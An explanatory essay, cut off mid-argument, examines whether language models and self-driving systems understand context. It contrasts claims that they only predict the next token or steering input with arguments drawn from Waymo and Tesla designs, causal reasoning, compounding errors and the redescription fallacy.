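# Do language models and self-driving systems understand context? Statistical prediction and situational reasoning

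## What the dispute is about, and how the two kinds of system work

A language model is a neural network that developers first train to predict the next piece of text and then to answer questions, reason and carry out tasks. A self-driving system also uses neural networks, to turn camera images and other sensor readings into steering, braking and acceleration. In 2023 the engineer Missy Cummings argued in IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* that the two technologies rest on the same principles. She wrote that both use statistical reasoning to guess the next word, phrase or steering input, and that both give heavy weight to the most recent words or actions. In her view, neither can "understand" the situation, its context, or unobserved factors that a person would consider.

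Cummings was one of the US Navy's first female fighter pilots and now directs the autonomy and robotics center at George Mason University. In late 2021 she agreed to become senior safety adviser at the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US agency that regulates vehicle safety, and her article draws on what she saw there. Her claim covers both cars that drive themselves and the far more numerous cars that assist a human driver. She asked for closer government oversight of both, not a ban on either. She distinguished self-driving cars from language models by the consequences of a mistake, since "a self-driving car can kill you" while a language model may give its user nonsense.

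Researchers on the other side agree that these systems learn to predict, but argue that predicting text or traffic well requires some model of the situation behind it. Three terms are central to this dispute. *Context* means the facts of a situation that bear on what to say or do, whether or not they appear in the system's input. At a four-way stop, the order in which the cars arrived is context because it determines who goes next. An *unobserved factor* affects the outcome but is missing from the input, such as a child standing behind a parked van. An *unstated condition* is a requirement that nobody mentions but a person would apply anyway. For example, someone who asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash fifty meters away does not add that the car has to be there to be washed.

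Handling an unstated condition is different from handling an unobserved factor. A system can miss an unstated condition even when it has every relevant word. When a factor is unobserved, a human driver lacks the information too, so the best anyone can do is allow for what might be there.

### How a language model produces text

Language models process text as tokens, which are whole words or parts of words. Given the text so far, the network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, written P(tokenᵢ | token₁, …, tokenᵢ₋₁). In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) give the example "To be or not to", after which a model might rate "be" the most probable next token.

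After "The road was icy, so she drove", a language model might give "slowly" a probability of 0.62, "carefully" 0.21, "home" 0.06 and "fast" 0.01, with the other 0.10 spread over the rest of its vocabulary (these figures are invented). During training, the network's penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next in the text. The penalty is about 0.48 if that token was "slowly" and about 2.81 if it was "home". An algorithm then adjusts the network's weights so that the penalty would have been smaller, and repeats this over a vast amount of text. To lower the average penalty, the network has to use whatever in the earlier words helps predict the next one, including the difference that "icy" makes. To write, it selects a token, adds it to the text and computes the probabilities again.

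Cummings's remark about recent words only loosely describes how current language models work. Nearly all of them are transformers, networks whose attention mechanism weighs earlier tokens by learned relevance, not just by how recent they are. Millière and Buckner give the example "The student chose the class because it was easy", in which attention lets the network link "it" to "class".

This first stage, pretraining, often uses trillions of words from books, websites and computer code. It produces a base model, which continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. If it receives a question, it may well continue with more questions, because lists of questions are common on the internet. Developers then make the model usable through post-training. They train it on chosen examples of requests and good responses, then on human rankings of its answers. For reasoning and software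 work, they also reward results that a program can check, such as a correct sum or code that passes its tests.

After post-training, the model still produces one token at a time from a list of probabilities. But the probabilities no longer estimate how a text found on the internet would continue, because training has shifted them towards answers that people preferred or that turned out correct. "Guessing the next word" is therefore a fair description of how a finished chatbot produces text, but it leaves out part of what its developers trained it to do.

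### How a driving system produces a path

For most of the field's history, engineers built self-driving software as a chain of stages. Suppose a cyclist is approaching a parked truck from behind. The perception stage finds the cyclist in the sensor data and records a position, a speed and a label. The prediction stage lists what the cyclist may do next and gives each option a probability, with a high one for swinging out around the truck. The planning stage chooses a path that avoids the likely movements, obeys traffic law and keeps the ride smooth. A controller then converts the path into steering and braking. Engineers can inspect what each stage passes to the next, which makes faults easier to trace, but a later stage gets only the information that the earlier one passes on.

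A different approach, imitation learning, trains a network to output what a human expert did in the recorded situation. This approach most closely resembles how language models are trained, because a recording shows what the driver did next, just as a page of text shows which word came next, and nobody has to write rules. Developers can add reinforcement learning, in which the system drives in simulation and receives rewards or penalties for what happens.

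Tesla has taken this furthest among the large carmakers. Its system is an end-to-end driving model, a single trained network that turns sensor data into driving commands without separate hand-built stages. Ashok Elluswamy (2026), who leads the company's AI team, said in a February talk, *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*, that the network takes in video from eight cameras along with the car's speed and steering, sound, and navigation instructions. Thirty seconds of this input comes to roughly two billion tokens. The network outputs two numbers, the steering angle and the acceleration or braking for the next time step, and training pushes these towards what a human driver did or what earned the most reward. The long history is for cases like the four-way stop, where the car needs a record of who came first.

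Elluswamy argues against the chain with examples such as a large puddle. The car should avoid puddles and also stay out of the oncoming lane. When it can't do both, the right choice depends on whether anything is coming and how far ahead the road is visible. He doubts that engineers can write down all such trade-offs, and thinks a network can learn them from enough driving. He also concedes that, with so much input and so little output, the network can easily learn to rely on the wrong cue.

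Few, if any, deployed systems fit Cummings's phrase more closely than this company's product, which an engineer there describes as a network that computes the next steering input.

Some driving models, called vision-language-action models, take in camera images and output both written reasoning and a path for the car. In *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future*, Elluswamy (2025) told a computer vision workshop that Tesla's network can similarly write out its reasoning before acting when a situation needs it, but otherwise outputs control commands directly, because writing takes time that a moving car may not have.

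### Where "guessing the next steering input" fits, and where it does not

Waymo began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project and now runs driverless taxis. It has moved from many small modules to a few large networks but has chosen not to merge everything into one. *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (August 2026) describes the company's design. Its cars combine cameras with lidar, which measures the shape of the surroundings with laser pulses, and radar, which tracks speed and works through rain and fog. They also carry a detailed map. Waymo treats the map as one more input, a kind of memory of the street, so the onboard computer has more capacity to process what is new, such as a detour or a temporary stop sign.

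Waymo's earlier post *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes the internal layout. One network combines the camera, lidar and radar data and produces a list of objects and their properties, along with learned numerical summaries that later parts can use. A second, slower network is a vision-language model trained with Google's Gemini, and it handles rare scenes whose meaning matters more than their geometry. Waymo gives the example of a burning vehicle ahead, where the lanes may be physically clear but the car should take another route or turn around. Both networks feed a decoder that predicts what other road users will do and generates the car's own path. A separate layer checks that path before the car follows it.

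Cummings's phrase describes the decoder fairly well, because Waymo relied heavily on human driving to train the system and the decoder produces a likely continuation of the scene. But the decoder generates a path and forecasts for other road users, rather than a single steering value. The phrase fits the other parts badly. Lidar measures the distance to an object even if nothing like it was in the training data, although a trained network still has to interpret the reading, and the map holds facts about a street before the car arrives there. Reinforcement learning in simulation makes the phrase less accurate still, because the reward depends on what a maneuver leads to rather than on whether a human would have made it.

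Waymo presents these differences as safety requirements. Srikanth Thirumalai, the vice president who wrote the August post, told Axios in *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that the company had tried pure end-to-end systems and that they did not meet its safety standard at the scale on which it operates. Axios pointed out that the standards Waymo recommends also favor a company with Waymo's head start. Elluswamy was promoting Tesla's product. Both men are good sources on how their own systems work, but weaker ones on whose design is better.

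The closest real parallel to a language model comes from Waymo's research. Seff, Cera and colleagues (2023), in *MotionLM*, treated traffic as a kind of text. They cut the movement of each road user into half-second steps and replaced each step with a token that encodes how the displacement along two axes changes from the step before. With 13 options per axis there are 13 × 13 = 169 tokens, a tiny vocabulary by the standards of language, and one of them means "carry on as before". An eight-second forecast for two interacting road users is then a sequence of 32 tokens. The model assigns the whole sequence a probability:

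p(A₁, …, A_T | S) = ∏ₜ ∏ₙ p(aₜⁿ | A₍<ₜ₎, S)

Here S is the scene (the road layout, the traffic lights and everyone's recent movement), aₜⁿ is the token for road user n at step t, and A₍<ₜ₎ stands for the earlier tokens of all the modeled road users. Each user's predicted next move depends on what all of them have done so far, so a forecast can have one car yield because another has begun to change lanes. Training maximizes the probability of the recorded movements, as in language model pretraining but with movements in place of words. Seff and colleagues did not claim that the model captures causes, partly because recordings leave out factors that influenced the drivers. Cummings makes a similar point about unobserved factors, but Seff and colleagues added that such limits had not prevented strong forecasts.

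MotionLM forecast the behavior of road users in general. Two years later, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, applied the method to the Waymo car's own path as well. They trained models on 447,000 hours of driving by the company's safety drivers to predict the next eleven seconds from the previous five. As they added computing power, prediction error fell along the same kind of smooth curve that researchers had found for language models, and driving in simulation also improved. But for a given amount of training computation, the best motion model was about fifty times smaller than the best language model. The team attributed this partly to the amount of data needed to cover uncommon driving situations.

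In this research, the car's next token is a guess at a human driver's next movement. The input is a list of road users, lane lines and traffic lights that the car's perception system has already identified, not raw text or video, so a child whom no sensor has detected is not on the list. Waymo says its taxis use a decoder that forecasts and plans, but it does not mention this vocabulary of tokens, so the parallel with language models is well supported for the research but less certain for the cars on the road.

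### Driver assistance and driverless operation

Cummings applied her claim to both driver assistance and driverless cars, which differ in who has to catch a mistake. In driver assistance, which engineers call Level 2, the automation steers and brakes while a human must supervise at all times. In a driverless car, nobody in the car has that duty. Waymo's taxis are Level 4, meaning they drive themselves within an operating domain, the set of roads, speeds and weather conditions the company has cleared them for.

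Tesla sells driver assistance and has begun to offer rides without supervision. Its *Form 10-K* (2025), the annual report to US regulators, describes the systems in customers' cars as driver assistance and holds the driver responsible for "remaining fully engaged". The most advanced package, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), had 1.48 million active subscriptions at the end of June, according to Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026). Tesla states in a footnote to the update that the package "does not make the vehicle autonomous". By July, its Robotaxi service was carrying passengers without supervision in six cities in Texas and Florida, but it still used a safety driver in the San Francisco Bay Area.

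An attentive supervisor can supply context that the network lacks, and may do so without noticing. If a driver slows down near a school, for example, no one learns whether the system would have slowed by itself. Waymo makes a version of this argument when it says that human supervision can smooth over novel situations. A good record under supervision is therefore evidence about the network and the driver together. A driverless car has to handle the school by itself, stop, or get help from people working remotely.

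### Where the positions part

Both sides accept that these systems compute probabilities learned from data, but they disagree about what follows from that. Skeptics hold that such a system matches patterns and will fail when a situation differs too much from its training examples. Their opponents answer that knowing how a network was trained is not enough to tell what it can do. Millière and Buckner agree with the opponents on this point and call inferring a network's limits from its training the redescription fallacy, though they grant that language models often fail when a task is changed superficially. Understanding may also come in several kinds and degrees, in which case some of the disagreement is about what the word means.

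Much of the rest can be tested by experiment. Researchers can look inside a network for a model of the situation, or ask a language model about the car wash. They can change one fact in a traffic scene to see whether the car responds to the pedestrian or to something that usually accompanies pedestrians. They can also test whether the reasoning a driving model writes affects its path, and what the car does beside a van that might hide a child. Crash records are more direct evidence of safety than of understanding, and people who interpret them the same way may still disagree about how much proof a company owes the public before it removes the driver.

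## The case that prediction is not understanding

Cummings supports her claim about understanding with a narrower one about uncertainty. In an article for IEEE Spectrum, she recalls Watson, the IBM question-answering system that had people worrying about doctors' jobs a decade earlier. Watson guessed well, she wrote, but had no real knowledge to draw on when someone had to act on imperfect information. She thinks today's language models likewise cannot cope with missing information or assess whether an estimate is good enough for the purpose at hand. Driving systems, she argues, have the same problem when the world no longer matches their training data, and she cites several crashes of Cruise robotaxis. The mismatch can also grow without any change to the software, since a network trained on one city's buses may misjudge another's.

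### Probability and judgment

A probability is not a judgment, but engineers have a standard way to get from one to the other by weighting each outcome by how bad it would be. Suppose a network gives a 3 percent probability that the object ahead is a rock and a 97 percent probability that it is a paper bag. A system that acted on its best guess would drive on. If hitting a rock does 1,000 units of harm and braking does 5, driving on has an expected harm of 0.03 × 1,000 = 30 units, so the system should brake even though the object is probably a bag.

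Cummings's claim that models can't assess their own estimates is too strong. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) showed that before post-training, the model's confidence in its answers to multiple-choice exam questions closely matched how often it was right. Post-training made the match worse. But exam questions resemble a great deal of training text. In a street scene unlike anything in the recordings, nothing guarantees that the 3 percent estimate is accurate, and the system may not detect that the scene is unfamiliar.

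The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has made this point about unfamiliar cases since 2016. He said then that a person who knows little about parades can still see a crowd in the road and decide to wait, whereas a car might fail to match the crowd to its stored examples of individuals. In 2023, in *Face It, Self-Driving Cars Still Haven't Earned Their Stripes*, Marcus acknowledged that snow and rain had become less of a problem but argued that there would always be new strange cases. A driverless car had just got stuck in wet concrete. Waymo uses its slower vision-language network to address such cases, but this helps only to the extent that the network can handle scenes that are new to it too.

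In Physics Today's *Q&A* (September 2026), Cummings later gave another reason for distrust, observing that a language model will answer the same question differently if someone types it in twice. "Neural nets are nondeterministic by design," she said, which makes them creative but also unpredictable. She said there "has never been a worse idea" than putting language models in charge of weapons, and she objected just as firmly to putting them in charge of nuclear reactors. Her rule for generative AI, given on a slide from her keynote *Systems Engineering & Safety-Critical AI*, is "Never in safety-critical systems".

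Her statement is wrong as a description of neural networks. A trained network is a fixed calculation that turns the same input into the same list of probabilities. The variety comes from the next step, when the software draws a token at random from the list. Developers can switch off this randomness by setting a parameter called temperature to zero, which makes the software always take the most probable token. A driving network that outputs a single path does not have to draw anything at random.

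In practice, the output of commercial language models varies a little even at temperature zero. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines, 2025) traces the cause to rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together, and how many it takes at once affects the order of its additions. Occasionally the tiny difference changes which of two almost equally probable tokens the model chooses.

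The company sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to an open model, Qwen3-235B, 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All of them were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City", and the answers diverged further from there. After the engineers made the additions run in the same order every time, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, this change increased the time for a job from 26 seconds to 42.

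So engineers can make a network repeatable if they accept the tradeoffs. This would help investigators replay a crash, but it would not make the network more reliable, because a deterministic system can give the same wrong answer every time. Cummings made a better version of the argument in 2023. She noted that a different sun angle can change how a car behaves on the same stretch of road, and that reordering the words of a prompt can change a chatbot's reply. This sensitivity to irrelevant details does not come from random draws, and repeatability offers little protection against it because a car never receives exactly the same input twice.

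### Form without meaning

Some skeptics would not count even perfect probabilities as understanding. In *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), Bender and Koller (2020) argued that a system trained only on text cannot learn what the text means, however much text it has. They use *form* for the observable side of language, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file. They define *meaning* as a relation between form and something outside language, written as a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is an intent that a speaker can use e to convey. Understanding is getting from e to i. A collection of text contains the expressions but not the intents, so in their view it gives a learner no way to connect the two.

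Their best-known illustration resembles John Searle's Chinese room, in which a man answers questions in a language he does not know by following a rulebook. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. A hyperintelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is very good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies accurately. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

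The octopus handles small talk well. When A sends plans for a coconut catapult, the octopus doesn't know what a coconut or a rope is, but it can reply "Cool idea, great job!" because B responded that way to similar messages. Then a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and begs for advice on making a weapon, and the octopus can't give any useful advice. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, answered "You're not going to get away with this!" when Bender and Koller typed in a similar plea.

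A current chatbot would give A sensible advice, partly because its training text includes survival manuals and accounts of bear attacks, while the octopus had only two people's chatter to learn from. Bender and Koller could answer that the chatbot merely reproduces advice and A supplies the meaning, so the principle might still hold even though the prediction failed.

A concession in the same paper is a more serious problem for its argument. In a second thought experiment, Bender and Koller imagined a model trained on all the Java code on GitHub, without any program's inputs or outputs, and then asked to execute a program. They held that it could not, because the code alone does not show what running it does. Colleagues pointed out that the code on GitHub includes unit tests, which state the output a piece of code should give for a particular input. Bender and Koller accepted that a learner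 equipped to interpret those tests would have "partial grounding". By that standard, ordinary text also contains a great deal of partial grounding, since recipes, repair manuals and laboratory reports record what someone did and what resulted. Post-training adds more through ratings and checked results. The argument may be valid for a system trained on form alone, but few systems in use are trained that way.

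The objection that a network has to work out what words refer to from other words has almost no force against driving systems. The pedestrian in a camera image caused that image, and the network's output moves a car toward or away from the same pedestrian. Cummings's parallel between the two technologies fails on this point because driving systems have an advantage over language models here, although they can still misread the image.

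A year after the octopus thought experiment, Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues (2021) gave the skeptical view its slogan in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. Much of the paper concerns other matters, including the energy that large models use and the prejudices in their training text. But it also describes a language model as stitching together sequences of words from its training data "without any reference to meaning", and warns that readers will assume an intention behind any fluent text, as A did with the octopus's messages.

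As Pietsch (2026) notes in *Words as Difference Makers*, language models produce meaningful sequences that appear nowhere in their training text, so "stitching together" describes their output poorly. The slogan also encourages the redescription fallacy. Its warning still holds, whether or not the models understand anything, because fluency and high test scores are both weak evidence of understanding. Bender and Koller cite an experiment by Niven and Kao on BERT, an early language model that had scored surprisingly well on a test of reasoning about arguments. When the experimenters added copies of the questions with one part negated, so that telltale words no longer pointed to the right answer, BERT's score fell to chance.

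### Knowing what is relevant

A driver who sees a ball roll into the street ignores nearly everything else she sees and knows. How could a machine do the same? John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes ran into a technical form of this question in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence* (1969), when they tried to describe actions in formal logic. A program cannot conclude that a red block is still red after being moved unless it has a rule that moving an object doesn't change its color. With 100 kinds of action and 1,000 facts, a programmer might need to write close to 100,000 such rules. McCarthy and Hayes named this the *frame problem*.

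The philosopher Daniel Dennett broadened the frame problem into a puzzle about relevance in *Cognitive Wheels* (1984). A robot has to rescue its spare battery from a room with a time bomb. It pulls out the wagon holding the battery, but the bomb is on the same wagon. The designers build a second robot that works out the consequences of its actions before it acts. It has just proved that pulling out the wagon won't change the color of the walls, and is still working through other consequences, when the bomb explodes. They design a third to ignore irrelevant consequences, but it is still outside the room, ruling out thousands of them one at a time, when the bomb explodes.

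The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) that adding more rules would never enable a program to determine what is relevant. A rule about relevance applies only in certain situations, so the program needs another rule to recognize the situation, and so on without end. In his view, people escape this regress because their bodies, skills and needs already make a few things stand out.

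Neural networks avoid the form of the problem that defeated Dennett's robots, because they do not store facts as sentences and check them one by one. Pietsch describes how relevance emerges from training. The network starts with small random weights, so no input word has much more influence than any other at first. Training on a vast variety of texts strengthens the connections that help predict the next word and leaves the rest near zero. For instance, in a sentence that gives the German for "dog", both "dog" and "German" matter to the prediction of "Hund". The network multiplies irrelevant words by almost nothing, so it never has to list what to ignore.

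Dreyfus anticipated this answer. In the 1992 edition of his book, retitled *What Computers Still Can't Do*, he discussed neural networks as an alternative to rules but doubted that a network would generalize from its examples as people do unless it shared human needs and something like a human body. This version of the objection still holds. A network can rank what is relevant, but its ranking reflects what mattered in the training data and may be wrong when the deciding fact is one that people rarely write down, such as that a car has to be at the car wash to be washed.

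### Seeing, doing and imagining otherwise

The computer scientist Judea Pearl distinguishes three levels of question about causes. In *The Book of Why* (2018), written with Dana Mackenzie, he calls them seeing, doing and imagining:

- Seeing: how likely is y, given that x is observed? This is P(y | x).
- Doing: how likely is y if someone makes x happen? This is P(y | do(x)).
- Imagining: given that x′ and y′ in fact happened, how likely is it that y would have happened under x instead? This is P(yₓ | x′, y′).

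Next-token prediction and imitation learning both train a network on the first level, association, and answers at that level do not in general settle questions about interventions or counterfactuals. Suppose that in traffic recordings windshield wipers are running half the time, and traffic is slow 90 percent of the time when they are on and 10 percent of the time when they are off. That is enough to predict slow traffic from wipers, since P(slow | wipers on) = 0.9. Now suppose that an official orders everyone to run their wipers at randomly chosen times. If rain had caused both the wiper use and the slow traffic in the recordings, and drivers had used their wipers exactly when it rained, then P(slow | do(wipers on)) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. If the wipers themselves had slowed people down, it would be 0.9. The recordings are the same in both cases, so more of them would not help. A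 researcher could settle the matter by measuring the rain, but only by also assuming something about what causes what.

Even experiments leave some questions at the third level open. If half the drivers in a trial of a collision alarm stop in time with the alarm and half stop in time without it, the alarm may affect nobody, or it may save some drivers and startle an equal number into a crash. The trial can't show whether a particular driver who crashed with the alarm on would have stopped without it.

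A good reply for language models is that text contains much more than passive observations. Researchers publish trials in which they assigned treatments at random, and accident investigators explain what would have prevented a crash. A model trained on such reports can learn from other people's experiments without doing any itself. Pietsch goes further and compares training itself to the experimental method, as when an investigator flips one light switch at a time to find out which lamp it controls. He argues that varied text similarly shows which words make a difference to what follows. The comparison is strained because the method works only if all other relevant conditions stay the same, and nobody controls the text on the internet in that way. Pietsch also grants that the structure a model finds in text matches the world only if its developers chose the texts well.

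In *Causal Parrots*, Zečević and colleagues (2023) argued that language models repeat causal facts that people have already established and written down. This can still answer many practical questions correctly. It helps least with causal questions that nobody has answered yet, unless the model can act and observe the results, as some models now can, for example by running programs they have written.

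Driving recordings rarely come with explanations. They show that the driver braked, but not why or what would have happened otherwise. Pearl's point therefore applies more strongly to a car trained purely by imitation than to a language model. Reinforcement learning in simulation partly fills this gap by letting the system act and observe the results, but the system learns the causal relationships that engineers built into the simulator, which may differ from those on the street.

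### Errors that accumulate

Yann LeCun, who received the 2018 Turing Award and was for years Meta's chief AI scientist, put forward an argument in 2023 that needs no theory of meaning or causation. Language models build on their own output, so mistakes should pile up. If each step fails independently with probability e, a run of n steps is entirely right with probability

P(all correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

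LeCun concluded that language models that generate text one token at a time were doomed because their errors compound. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) sets out the calculation. If each token has a 1% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, the chance of generating 100 tokens without an error is about 37%. For 1,000 tokens, it is about one in 23,000.

The arithmetic is right, but the result depends heavily on the assumption that errors occur independently. In 100 runs of 100 steps each, an average error rate of 1 percent means 100 errors. They could all fall in a single run, leaving the other 99 flawless, or be spread one to a run, leaving none flawless. The same error rate is therefore compatible with any success rate from 0 to 99 percent, and independence gives about 37 percent.

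Errors in language models cluster. *Toward Epistemic Stability* (2026) describes the usual pattern, in which a model misreads one requirement early and everything that depends on it fails too. If the average error rate stays the same, this clustering raises the chance of a perfect result above what it would be if errors were independent, because the errors fall in fewer runs. The paper suggests instead that clustering can lower that chance.

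Dependence can still do harm if earlier mistakes raise the rate of later ones. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) offers a simple formula in which the probability of failure at step t is q(1 + c)ᵗ⁻¹, where q is the rate at the start and c measures the influence of earlier errors. With q = 1 percent and c = 0.02, the hundredth step fails about 7 percent of the time. The formula is illustrative and was not fitted to data, but *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that on long, repetitive tasks errors increase more than in proportion to length.

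LeCun's formula also assumes that a mistake is final. *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) makes the same assumption when it describes an early error as one the model cannot itself roll back. The wrong token does stay in the text, but the model can still write a correction after it, and Arbuzov and colleagues call such self-correction routine. If a model repairs a fraction r of its errors before they matter, the chance of success becomes (1 − e(1 − r))ⁿ. With r = 0.9, a run of 100 steps succeeds 90 percent of the time instead of 37. At 1,000 steps the figure is back to 37 percent, so correction at a constant rate makes longer runs feasible, but the chance of success still decays with length.

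Checking the finished result is more powerful. If a program can check whether an answer is correct, a model that succeeds 37 percent of the time has a 99 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. This works for code that has to pass tests and for proofs that software can verify, but not if every attempt repeats the same misunderstanding.

Arbuzov and colleagues also reject the idea that every token is equally likely to be wrong. They cite a measurement in which only about 9 percent of tokens depended on distant context, and suggest that a long text contains a limited number of real decisions, with easily predicted wording between them. If so, reliability would fall much more slowly than LeCun's formula predicts, and might level off. They present this as a synthesis of others' findings, since nobody has measured all the quantities together on one benchmark.

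Errors can also compound in self-driving systems that learn by copying human drivers. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that when a system copies an expert, its total error can in the worst case grow with the square of the number of steps. One small error can put the system in a situation the expert never faced, where it has no example to copy and makes more errors. A car constantly receives new sensor data and can use it to correct a slight drift, as a human driver would, but it can't attempt a left turn ten times and keep the best attempt.

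### LeCun and Marcus in 2026

LeCun has since left Meta and founded AMI Labs, reportedly raising $1 billion to pursue an alternative to language models, so he has a stake in the outcome. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that in July he called the models useful but said they would not lead to real intelligence. In October he told an audience in Seoul that they do not reliably understand physical laws or predict the consequences of actions (Nam, 2026, *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*). The Korean-language *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (Park, 2026) quotes him as saying on the same day that current AI replays the knowledge humanity has accumulated, except in mathematics and software development. Programs can check a model's work most easily in those two fields.

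LeCun also argues from the amount of data. In an interview that Yang (2026) summarized in the Chinese-language *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能*, he estimated that a large model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens of about three bytes each, or roughly 100 terabytes. A four-year-old has received about the same amount through the optic nerve, at about two megabytes a second over some 16,000 waking hours. LeCun infers that text alone can never produce human-level intelligence.

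The arithmetic is correct, but the inference is weak, because the number of bytes does not measure how much a learner can get from them. What a person sees is nearly identical from one moment to the next, whereas people write down what they think is worth recording. Children born blind also learn how objects behave, though they can learn from touch and movement, which a text model lacks. The argument also does not apply directly to a driving network that learns from video. LeCun's own alternative, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, also learns by prediction. It predicts an abstract summary of what will happen next, leaving out details that nobody could forecast. LeCun therefore doubts that predicting *text* leads to understanding, but he does not reject prediction in general.

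Marcus has long argued that neural networks need symbolic world models, which are explicit records of objects, their states and the rules that govern them. In September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which scored 63 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a test of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, and 99 percent with different software around the model. The organization that runs the test found that Astra kept compact notes on the state of each puzzle and on what each control did. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called the system impressive and found it "extraordinarily vindicating" that an OpenAI product builds symbolic world models. He still expects trouble with open-ended tasks in the real world, and he thinks the key question is how robust the new ability is.

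## The case that predicting well requires a model of the situation

Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, gave the best-known argument against the skeptics in March 2023, the day after the company released GPT-4. He was talking to Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, and Alan Thompson published the transcript as *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023). Sutskever asked Huang to imagine a detective novel with a complicated plot. On the last page, the detective gathers the suspects and starts to name the criminal, and the task is to predict the next word. A predictor can use grammar to tell that the word is a name and word counts to tell which names are common in the book. To do better, it has to work out what the clues imply.

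Sutskever concluded that a network trained to predict text learns "some representation of the process that produced the text", and that better prediction requires a more detailed one. He also had an answer to LeCun's later argument about the amount of data. He estimated that a person hears about a billion words in a lifetime, and so depends heavily on sight. A model that reads trillions of words can pick up facts that people rarely write down. For example, models trained only on text place red closer to orange than to blue.

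One correct guess about the murderer in a detective novel would prove little. The training text may include reviews that give away the ending, or the network may have learned that the least suspicious character in such books is often guilty. The events in a novel also follow an author's plan, so a network could become good at predicting plots without learning much about crime.

The argument is stronger for answers that nobody has written yet. *Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?*, a page on the website If Anyone Builds It, uses the example of a student interviewing a physics professor. To predict the professor's answer to a new question, a network has to predict how she will understand the question, what she knows and how she will apply that knowledge. If it does this reliably, it can reason about physics at least as well as she can. That inference is hard to fault, but only tests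 can show whether a particular network predicts new answers that well.

### What training aims at and what it produces

Millière and Buckner find two mistakes in the redescription fallacy, the inference that a network trained to predict tokens can do nothing else. People who make this inference ignore post-training, and they treat the score that developers used to train a system as a complete description of what the system does.

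Grammar is a simple example. After "The keys to the cabinet", a good language model gives "are" a higher probability than "is", although the nearest noun is singular. The training penalty depends only on the probability the model gave to the next token, but a network that has learned to find the subject gets a lower penalty.

A more careful skeptic accepts this but says that networks *interpolate*, handling cases similar to their training examples, and do not reliably *extrapolate* to cases with little or no support in the training data. Millière and Buckner cite an experiment that showed modest extrapolation in a domain with regular rules. Researchers trained models only on text in which every verb stood right next to its subject, and the models still chose the correct verb form when many words separated the two.

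Millière and Buckner accept that we can learn something about a model's limits from its training. Mathematicians can prove that a transformer of a given design cannot solve certain problems without changes, and a network's abilities can often be traced back to its data, as when a model that has read thousands of chess games can suggest moves. The blogger Scott Alexander extended the argument about training objectives to people in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026). Evolution selected human beings for survival and reproduction, but a person doing a sum is not thinking about reproduction. The genome can't contain knowledge that differs from person to person, such as a native language or a mother's face. It could in theory contain other knowledge, such as how to walk, but it is too small for that to be worthwhile. So evolution produced brains that learn. According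 to predictive coding, a theory in neuroscience, they learn largely by predicting the next sensation and adjusting when they are wrong. A brain that has to predict what a tiger will do learns about tigers. A child learns to add partly because addition correctly predicts the teacher's next word after "three plus three is".

Alexander compares AI companies to evolution, and next-token prediction in language models to next-sensation prediction in people. Citing a study of how Claude places line breaks, he argues that in both cases learning produces procedures that need not look like prediction. He concludes that calling a language model "just" a next-token predictor confuses the prediction task with the procedures learned from it, because people are next-sensation predictors in the same sense.

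The analogy is imperfect, as Alexander partly concedes. He calls the match between predictive coding and next-token prediction close but not exact, and he postpones the question of how tokens differ from sensations. That difference matters to the skeptics because people choose what to write, so text can leave out things that the senses would pick up. A child can also push a cup off a table and watch it fall, which is doing in Pearl's terms, whereas pretraining is only seeing. Predictive coding is also a theory about the brain that neuroscientists still debate.

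One of his own examples helps the other side. A monk who takes a vow of celibacy uses a brain that evolution shaped for reproduction, but he lives in conditions very different from those that shaped it. Similarly, a network shaped to predict well on its training data may behave quite differently in other conditions, and Cummings fears this happening in a car.

The levels argument also applies to the word suggestions on an old phone. That software was also built to predict the next word, and it contains almost no information about tigers. So Alexander has removed a bad reason for denying that language models understand, but his argument gives no reason to think that they do. A reason would have to come from how well a system predicts and what information it needs to predict that well.

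### How an ideal predictor weighs hidden causes

Probability theory makes the idea behind the detective novel exact. Let z stand for a fact that the input does not contain, such as who the murderer is or whether a child is about to run into the road. The best possible prediction takes each value that z could have, works out what would probably happen in that case, and weights the result by how probable the case is:

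P(next | context) = Σ_z P(next | z, context) × P(z | context)

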